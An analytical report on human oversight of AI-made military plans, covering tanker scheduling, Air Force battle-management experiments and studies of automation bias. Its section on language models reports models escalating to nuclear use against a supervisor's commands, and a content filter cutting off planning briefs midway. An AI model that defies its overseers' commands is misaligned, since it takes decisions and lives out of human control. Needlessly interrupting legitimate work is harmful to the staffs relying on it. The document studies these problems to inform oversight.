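An invented example shows what can go wrong. Four receivers need 35, 30, 25 and 20 thousand pounds of fuel, 110 thousand in total. Each tanker can deliver 60 thousand pounds and burns another 40 thousand in flight. Two tankers are enough, and there are two ways to pair the receivers within that limit. A third tanker could fly with a full load and wait in reserve.

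| Plan | Tanker 1 gives | Tanker 2 gives | Tanker 3 | Fuel the tankers burn | Receivers served if any one tanker drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 + 25 | 30 + 20 | none | 80 | 2 |
| B | 35 + 20 | 30 + 25 | none | 80 | 2 |
| C | 35 + 25 | 30 + 20 | reserve | 120 | 4 |

If a tanker fails to take off under plan A or B, the other has 60 thousand pounds of fuel to give out. The three smallest requests add up to 75 thousand, so at most two receivers get all the fuel they requested. Under plan C, the reserve tanker takes over the missing tanker's receivers, and if the reserve breaks down, the other two carry on as planned.

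Software that minimises fuel burned ranks A and B joint first and C last. If it shows the planner two options, they will be A and B, which differ only in which aircraft meet which tankers and fail in the same way.

The ranking makes sense only if tankers are very reliable or if missing a refuelling does little harm. Suppose each tanker has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out, independently of the others. Plan A then leaves somebody without fuel 9.75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²). Plan C does so only if at least two of the three tankers drop out, which happens about 0.7 per cent of the time. The third tanker therefore reduces the risk by about nine percentage points for an extra 40 thousand pounds of fuel. It is worth including if the commander would give up more than about 443 thousand pounds of fuel to prevent one such failure (40 ÷ 0.09025), but an objective function that counts only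 fuel gives no value to preventing it.

Losing a tanker is an ordinary event. Roza (2026), in *Why the Air Force tanker fleet is falling apart*, reports that most of the American fleet is over 60 years old and that its replacement has serious development problems. Fast replanning, which the Air Force lists among the auto-planner's benefits, helps when there is spare fuel in the air, but it can't supply 110 thousand pounds when only 60 thousand are available.

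A designer could fix the ranking by penalising missed refuellings, or by adding a rule that every receiver must still get its fuel after any one tanker drops out. The rule eliminates A and B. The designer could also leave the choice to the user. ARTIV, a program for planning military airlift, lets users ask for the fewest aircraft and least fuel, the fastest delivery, or the most resilience, which adds spare planes and crews. In Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024), retired general Paul Selva, whose company makes ARTIV, says the program saves aircraft and crews "unless you turn the resiliency knob really high". At least the person who decides whether to include spares can then see how many more aircraft and crews they require.

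Without such a control, the reviewer has to go looking for the weakness. Plan A contains no mistakes. The loads add up, no tanker gives more than it has, and every receiver has an appointment. To see what is wrong with it, a reviewer would have to ask:

- What was the software told to minimise, and did it count anything besides fuel?
- How much fuel can each tanker still give away after its last appointment? In plan A, tanker 1 has none.
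- If each tanker in turn fails to take off, which receivers go without, and what were they going to do?
- Could another tanker reach them in time, and is it compatible with them?
- What is the best plan with one more tanker, and how much extra fuel does it burn?
- Do the tankers share a base, a runway or a stretch of weather that could stop several of them at once?

Software could answer most of these questions by removing one tanker at a time and rerunning the schedule, but the third requires someone who knows what the receivers' missions are for.

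In *Risk-Aware Tanker Basing and Scheduling for Contested Air Refueling Operations*, Yoon and Hoch (2026) found a similar gap in a far larger schedule. They worked with a Lincoln Laboratory scheduler on a scenario with 375 tankers and 5,000 missions, in which enemy missiles threatened six of the 15 bases. They calculated each parked tanker's chance of loss as 1 − e^(−Λ*t*), where Λ is the hazard rate at the airfield and *t* is the hours it spends there. At a rate of 0.1 an hour, a tanker parked for a full day has a 91 per cent chance of loss. In the original schedule, 68 tankers had a chance of loss above 90 per cent.

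Yoon and Hoch then let each tanker move once to a safer base between flights, as long as every refuelling still took place. This cut the number above 90 per cent to 46 and very slightly reduced total fuel use, so the original schedule had included avoidable danger. Each change appears as one extra flight that a planner can accept or reject, which is much easier to judge than a new schedule for the whole fleet.

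### Where oversight is easy and where it stops

A tanker schedule is among the easiest machine-made military plans to supervise. People can count fuel, sorties and unfilled requests. A second program, or an officer with enough time, can check that no tanker is due to give away more fuel than it carries. The plan also takes effect within a day or so, and a pilot who finds no tanker will report it. The same centre makes a schedule every day, so planners see many results.

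Even here, planners learn little about rare failures from the feedback. On the assumptions above, plan A works nine days out of ten. A planner who approved it every morning for a week would have about an even chance of seeing no trouble, and could then reasonably conclude that the third tanker was a waste of fuel.

The larger difficulty is that a force's other operations depend on fuel. "If they don't have gas, they don't fly, and bombs don't get dropped," a tanker copilot says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Refuelers in the Desert*. Guerrero told the same conference that the Air Force had used a 2018 wargame to count missions cancelled because of fuel logistics, including after enemy attacks, and that the number was "not insignificant".

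People make some of these choices well before the daily schedule exists. The Air Force uses a program called Magellan to help allocate tankers and transport aircraft around the world, sometimes months ahead. The local centre then schedules the tankers it has, and strike planners work with the fuel this leaves them. Guerrero presented the tankers that Jigsaw saves as free to support combat elsewhere. That is a benefit, but those tankers are then no longer nearby when something unexpected happens.

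A percentage can also hide an operational choice. In another version of their method, Yoon and Hoch moved the tankers to safer bases before scheduling began. That removed all the risk on the ground, but it raised the risk in the air by 7.4 per cent and left 1 per cent of refuelling requests unfilled. How much those unfilled requests matter depends on which aircraft made them, and an analyst who looks only at the completion rate would not know.

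Suppose a pilot in the invented example goes down that night, and the aircraft covering the rescue needs 15 thousand pounds of fuel. Under plan A or B, the two tankers together have only 10 thousand pounds to spare, compared with 70 thousand under plan C. The rescue can then go ahead under A or B only if another receiver gives up its fuel, and a commander ought to decide whether that should be a strike or a patrol. But if the software that plans the rescue treats the tanker schedule as fixed, it will reject the rescue as impossible before the commander sees it. The planner who approved plan A that morning to save 40 thousand pounds of fuel will have made the decision, probably without knowing it, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for the result.

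## How good are the plans that machines propose?

Anyone with the right figures can check a tanker schedule by adding up the fuel, but grading a plan for a strike or a rescue takes military judgement. Few such grades are public, and most of those come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025. At each one, programmers from several companies and one military unit write planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, work through simulated problems with and without the tools.

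### Faster plans, and some that fail

DASH-1 dealt with how to respond to something on the battlefield, for example by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the tools cut the average decision time to a seventh and produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series, described the software's errors as "on par with human error". If he meant that the software got about the same share of answers wrong as people did, it also produced roughly three times as many wrong answers.

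Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that a mixed American and Canadian crew ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The practice they got in the first run probably made the tools look more effective. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but the result doesn't separate its effect from that of the tools.

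The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to pick the best available weapon system for destroying a given target. There are three public accounts of the results. The official one is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports figures from Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes at length Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same team, who spoke to journalists in September.

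| | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| Colonel Ohlund | 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Error rates similar to people's |
| General Claude | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 10 against 3 | Some options not completely viable |

The reported speeds differ. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes makes the machine 120 times faster, while Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times by comparing the time per option. Ohlund's much lower figure may include the time a person needs to read the options and choose. The reported quantities also differ, since the machine's ten options are only about three times as many as the humans' three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions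 for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem, so General Claude may have been describing a single run.

The difference over quality matters more. General Claude gave an example of a bad option: the software proposed using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not find the target. His remarks and the official release can both be true, because people make mistakes too. But the release mentions invalid recommendations without describing any, so someone reading only the release could not judge how serious the errors were.

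The War Zone calls such errors hallucinations, the usual word for things a model makes up. In the infrared case, though, the weapon and the target both existed, but the tool had not accounted for the weather. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time for "checks and balances". The official release partly supports him, because a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. One flaw had therefore made at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations invalid. Programmers can fix such a flaw quickly once somebody notices it, but until then it may affect every option on the commander's screen in the same way.

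### The 97 per cent result

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from single weapons to whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, routes and timing. The problems included planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that six company teams and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The tools took under a minute to produce options, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's options, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those people produced.

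That very large gap is the strongest published evidence that software can plan better than people. Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent appears to describe people in general. Picking out the top scorer after the test overstates how good it is. Suppose six tools each produce viable options 90 per cent of the time, and evaluators grade 30 options from each. By luck alone, the top scorer would reach 97 per cent or more in about 70 per cent of such tests. Luck could therefore explain the difference between a good tool and an excellent one, though not a lead of 49 percentage points over people. The official account gives no scores for the other tools.

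The people were also working outside their training. Most knew air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them an hour of problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered this material. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well an experienced staff plans a familiar mission, though it may be a better guide to the first days of a war, when staffs are likely to face unfamiliar problems in a hurry.

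The data favoured the software as well. Real performance data are classified, and getting new programs approved to use them can take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations, which were unfamiliar to operators who knew the real systems. The company with the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The 97 per cent figure therefore reflects the company's data preparation as well as the tool. At DASH-2, where data came in less neatly, a battle manager told DefenseScoop that tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message.

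Most of the DASH-3 test left out weather, so its score can't show whether anyone had fixed the best-known error in DASH-2, which came from ignoring cloud. Because the simulation couldn't fully include weather, the people running the exercise announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed.

Even the participants' praise suggests that "viable", in the 97 per cent figure, is a lower standard than it sounds. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six company tools was ready for operational use, whereas Henley's article calls AI "an essential tool for maintaining a strategic advantage".

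The result also makes it harder to decide where to use such software. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command and control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, where operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. In DASH-3, however, the software had its biggest advantage on problems that people had trouble planning themselves, and they would presumably also find the plans for those problems hardest to check.

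### What a viable option can lack

A viable option is one that evaluators think a force could carry out and that makes tactical sense. The official account of DASH-3 gives the score but not the scoring rules. It lists the factors the tools accounted for, including risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and routes over the ground. These mostly concern whether a plan is feasible, which is one of the Marine Corps' five tests for a course of action. A high score is much weaker evidence that the plan is acceptable, which is another of the tests.

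In an invented case, an enemy radar stands beside a clinic. One plan is to bomb the radar at noon, another is to bomb it at night when the clinic is empty, and a third is to jam it for an hour while a rescue helicopter flies past. All three could be viable. If the commander's intent is to get one helicopter through, jamming achieves it without endangering anyone in the clinic. An hour of jamming would not be enough if the intent is to keep the route open for a month. The noon strike might be unlawful because of the people it would kill. Any of the plans could go wrong if the enemy has a second radar and switches it on after the first goes quiet.

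The experiments touched on some of these matters. Ohlund said that the DASH-2 tools could rank options by the commander's intent, and AFCEA reports that rules of engagement, which state when forces may use weapons, influenced the DASH-1 recommendations. DefenseScoop reports that battle managers consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon. No published DASH score measures any of these three things separately, so a tool could score 97 per cent and still handle all of them badly.

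The enemy's reaction may be the hardest thing to include. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force intends to use AI to explore courses of action for both sides. Eliahu Niewood, who heads the service's studies and analysis, said on 30 November that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. He expects to use the same tools for both sides but warns that adversaries may think differently. An enemy simulated with the planner's own tools may miss the same weaknesses the planner does, and so be too easy to beat.

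The choice of graders also matters. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested language models on the analysis that comes before planning. They had four trained military planners make the same 190 pass-or-fail judgements on briefs the models wrote. The planners split evenly on 26 of them, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Another panel might therefore have given the DASH-3 tools a noticeably different score, although such disagreement would also affect the people's 48 per cent.

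### The 2026 sprints

In the Air Force's planning model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH linked three decisions that the 2025 sprints had tested separately. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the forces that could do it, and a third added the support they would need. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between different companies' tools.

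When tools are linked, an early mistake can carry through to the end, because the last tool may build a sound support plan around the wrong target or weapon. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three steps would be right throughout about 91 per cent of the time, and a chain of 13 about 67 per cent. Human checks between steps could improve these rates but would slow the process.

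The main figure from MASH comes from one captain, Adam Sochia, who said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool they could finish five or six. The team also had a week of practice, and the developers had been improving the tools as they went. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results. Neither account includes a viability score.

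Another sprint followed in July, according to a photo caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the official U.S. Air Force report published in September. The report describes a crew led by a Space Force officer and a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Software measured each run and showed the results to operators and developers straight away, but the report gives no figures for speed or viability. The Air Force could also have published how often the tools proposed something that the changed rules no longer allowed. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but the percentage of viable options will probably be a less informative measure for them.

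### Language models working alone

The Air Force didn't name the companies in these experiments, so outsiders can't tell how much of the software used language models. Researchers have tested such models separately, usually with no person involved in the decision. These tests show what a model tends to propose, but not what a commander would do with the proposal.

In the tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, published in October 2026, the best of 20 models met 62 per cent of the experts' requirements. The models met 72 per cent of the requirements about limits set by a higher headquarters, but only 31 per cent of those about what the commander would still need to know before deciding. Each brief contained three to five mistakes that the experts had listed in advance as traps, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and about two of these were critical. Giving models more computing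 time to reason made no consistent difference. One model's content filter cut off nine briefs partway through, which would be a serious fault in a tool that a staff relied on during a crisis.

The 62 per cent measures different work from the 97 per cent in DASH-3. In DASH-3, people had already stated the problem and one company had prepared the data, while the models in the other test had to work out the problem from incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether 62 per cent is better or worse than a good staff would score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mostly work for Scale AI, which makes a planning assistant that the U.S. military uses.

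Other researchers have asked whether models recommend too much force. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study by Rivera and colleagues from 2024, which put five models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models escalated early and unpredictably, occasionally as far as nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models despite their better reasoning, including nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

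Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. At most, a model under pressure reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of those with one. These percentages are rough because each model played only a dozen games against the others. Still, a planning tool that seems cautious in tests without a deadline may behave quite differently when a commander sets one.

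Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler format and far more runs. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and asked each model to recommend one of five actions for a country. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers. The combined rate averaged 31 per cent when the country was North Korea and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

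The result on consistency matters more for planning software. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A commander who sees only one answer cannot know that another run might have produced a far more drastic recommendation. One who adjusts the task order and reruns the software could also mistake this random variation for an effect of the adjustment.

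Applying these rates directly to military planning tools would be a mistake. A multiple-choice question leaves out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024 did compare models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. Payne describes those models, which were older than the ones in his own games, as significantly more aggressive than the experts.

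### Advice to people

Far less evidence exists on what happens when people receive a machine's plan and can reject it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 that used Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant. In the 18 July game, Donovan ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

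Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and a single team can't show how often this happens. Military training may help, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the U.S. Military Academy were less prone than the general public to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The exercise on 1 July went somewhat better. Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. People can therefore tone down the kind of advice that models give when tested alone. But the students never considered Taiwan, which their instructor thought essential, and the software's output didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is weak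 evidence for so broad a claim, especially as the students missed the same point, but it does show that consulting the software didn't fill the gap in their thinking.

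## Do the people who review machine options catch the bad ones?

No published experiment appears to have given commanders complete machine-made plans, some with deliberate flaws, and counted how many of the flaws they caught. The nearest evidence comes from wargames in which people chose between machine-made plans, and from experiments on simpler decisions, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. Players in the wargames accepted most plans with little analysis. In the experiments, people usually rejected wrong advice, and one experiment found that soldiers were warier of advice from a machine than from a person.

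### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss something because the software didn't flag it. Both happened in the U.S. Army War College exercises, an error of commission with the plan that ignored resource limits and an error of omission with the proposal that left out Taiwan.

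Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when evidence shows the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise.

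Overriding a machine can also prevent a disaster. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. Failing to override a machine can be fatal. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot air defence system, and a habit of leaving it on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. How often people override a machine is therefore a poor measure of how well they review its work. A reviewer who rejected every plan would catch all the bad ones but would also reject the good ones.

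People also tend to stay close to the first figure or proposal they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If the first option sends drones up a valley, a commander may spend the available time adjusting the drones' height and timing without asking whether to use the valley at all. Unlike automation bias, anchoring can happen even when the commander distrusts the plan and changes a lot of it.

### Three wargames with machine-made plans

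Clark and colleagues ran three wargames at CSBA. In the first, an American force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported its government against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, an American force confronted a regional power that was attacking its neighbours, and had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. The third was the attack on radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya.

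Each game had two American teams. The traditional team planned much as a military staff does today, with a force based on current Pentagon plans. The machine-assisted team's force was about as capable overall, but much of it consisted of smaller units that could combine in more ways. A command cell set this team's strategy and divided the work among three planning cells. In each turn, which represented two to six hours of the war, every planning cell chose one of three plans from the software. A control group then calculated the results.

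The players quickly accepted the software and most of its proposals "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues blame their crude version of the software, which had very simplified data on each unit and couldn't simulate a plan as a real system would. Those limits probably left players with little to analyse, but they were also a good reason to be suspicious of the plans.

Players could choose a plan with little study because each plan came with a rough score, called a figure of merit. A player who picks the highest of three scores without reading the plans will miss any flaw the scores don't reflect.

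Players were not allowed to write their own plan after rejecting the software's. This probably discouraged close reading too, because a player who found one bad movement could not simply correct it. Players did, however, learn roughly how the software worked by changing the enemy's strength, the priority of tasks or the amount of reconnaissance, then running it again and seeing how the plans changed.

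Some players asked for explanations the software couldn't give. They wanted a drawing of the manoeuvre and a list of communications links, which Clark and colleagues recommend for a real system. They also asked whether those links were likely to work and how much each unit contributed to the plan's chance of success.

Players asked what each unit contributed when they doubted that an unfamiliar group needed all its units and were tempted to break it up. They often questioned plans with unusual forces or tactics, so they did not accept everything. But they seem to have reacted to what looked strange, and a bad plan can look normal. Clark and colleagues also expected unusual plans to be one of the software's main benefits.

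The games offer some indirect evidence of anchoring. Players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time fine-tuning them, whereas the traditional team had to match forces to tasks from the beginning. Starting from a proposal made the machine-assisted team faster. It would also have kept players close to the software's first idea, but the games could not test whether a less similar plan would have been better.

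In the third game, the machine-assisted team reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team never reached them, and took so long over its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth. It also lost more than three times as much equipment by value. It's hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the software, because the machine-assisted team also had a different force and more people. Nobody played the enemy, which mostly followed a script. Clark and colleagues also assumed that engineers had already solved the main problems of supply, communications, autonomy and machine control.

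The games are limited as evidence about oversight mainly because they tested whether commanders could come to trust the software. Clark and colleagues counted quick acceptance as evidence that commanders could come to trust it. They did not plant bad plans among the good ones, so a team that accepted a bad plan without noticing would have looked like another success.

### Testing cadets against the public

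Horowitz and Kahn gave a much simpler task to far more people. Their survey asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

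If that pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them worse reviewers. The evidence on real experts is limited, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed correctly answered the questions about how AI works. A "strong background" therefore mostly meant having used AI or heard a lot about it.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. The course director invited 529 cadets, and *What is Human in Judgment?* reports results for 236 of them. It compares these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

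Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing. For the main comparison, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

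| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people did not switch to a correct answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |

In the third row, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. The uncertainty ranges are fairly wide, from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, but they don't overlap.

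The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets differ from the public in other ways. West Point selects them, they were far better at the task, and they took the survey three years later, after tools like ChatGPT had become common. Most were men, while most of the comparison group were women from several countries. After adjusting for the other differences, the researchers found that people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Lessons about AI are therefore a doubtful explanation, though military training in general might still be the cause.

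Training had no apparent effect on algorithm aversion. The researchers counted a person as averse when the AI gave correct advice and the person didn't switch to it, and the two groups did this about equally often. But this measure seems seriously flawed, because it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse. The researchers describe the rounds as ones in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet they count 516, which is almost every round with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with advice, which makes about 520.

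If so, the figures of about 45 per cent mostly reflect how often the advice was correct, which was half the time by design. The experiment would then provide little evidence on whether training reduces aversion. The number of people who switched to a wrong answer doesn't have this problem, since nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested rather than untested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group. Giving more weight to tested sources would be a good habit with real equipment, but it didn't help in this experiment because both kinds of source were equally likely to be wrong.

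Automation bias is probably more likely in reviewing a plan than in the cadets' task. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so any anchoring favoured their own judgement. A commander who asks software for options usually sees the machine's answer first. Cadets could also check an aircraft against three visible features, whereas the flaw in a plan may be something it leaves out. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

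### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, was a larger study that came closer to a real military decision. It used a replica of software that helps select targets. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information closed the gap in approval between the two sources.

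This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines, but weaker evidence that they catch bad recommendations. People who approve fewer strikes of every kind will approve fewer bad ones, even if they are no better at telling good strikes from bad. The effect of the extra detail is also unclear. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but if they made people more willing to approve the software's recommendations, they could have done so for bad ones too.

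Some people may ignore the software. In a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers watched people make decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations and concluded that people don't necessarily consider an AI tool's data. Someone who ignores the tool won't be misled by its errors but will also miss its correct warnings.

These results conflict with *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026), which states that people in high-stakes operations accept between 60 and 80 per cent of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. The cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and young civilians about 18 per cent. Different tasks could explain some of the gap, since a tired operator using a familiar system may behave differently from a volunteer looking at pictures of aircraft. But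 it would be a mistake to assume the higher figure applies to every military reviewer.

### What senior officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers much closer to high command than the cadets. They were students in October 2023 at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army might use in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

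Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a person shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the highest toll lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Lushenko concludes that officers don't defer uncritically to machines and that military leaders shouldn't take officers' trust for granted.

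The study is about trust in strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, but its scenario described equipment for soldiers in a war already under way. The study also measured what officers said and did not give them any advice to check, so officers who say they distrust imprecise software may still miss its errors.

The features that earned officers' trust in the survey could mislead them in a planning tool. The survey gave officers the technology's precision and the number of civilian deaths. A commander choosing a plan would often get these figures as estimates from the software itself. If the software's data doesn't show that a building is occupied, its estimate of civilian deaths will be too low, and a careful officer who looks first at that number will trust the plan too much.

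### More options than anyone can read

Even a very good reviewer needs time. At DASH-2, one company's tool produced about 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem and 100 hours for all of them. One minute is also very little time to check a plan's fuel, routes, weapons and effects on civilians.

In practice, software has to reject most of the options. If it shows only the three highest-ranked options for each problem, the reviewer has 60 to read, which takes an hour at the same pace. The ranking rule determines which three the reviewer sees, and no person sees the other 297, or 99 per cent. The reviewer may catch a bad plan among the three but can't recover a good one that the software rejected.

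Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). As an illustration, Shereshevsky suggests that a human-led process might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty a day. Shereshevsky worries about this increase even if every target is lawful. Armies have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they couldn't find it all, and a reviewer who checks only for mistakes would approve the whole list.

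### Better tools and weaker reviewers

Better software produces fewer bad options, but it may also make reviewers less likely to notice those that remain. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 options. The catch rates in this example are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for military plans.

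| | Bad options | Share caught (assumed) | Caught | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool | 30 | two-thirds | 20 | 10 |
| Better tool | 3 | one-third | 1 | 2 |

The better tool leads to fewer mistakes even though the reviewer has become half as good at finding them. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, three bad options would pass instead of ten. A military worried about automation bias therefore shouldn't prefer bad software to keep its officers alert.

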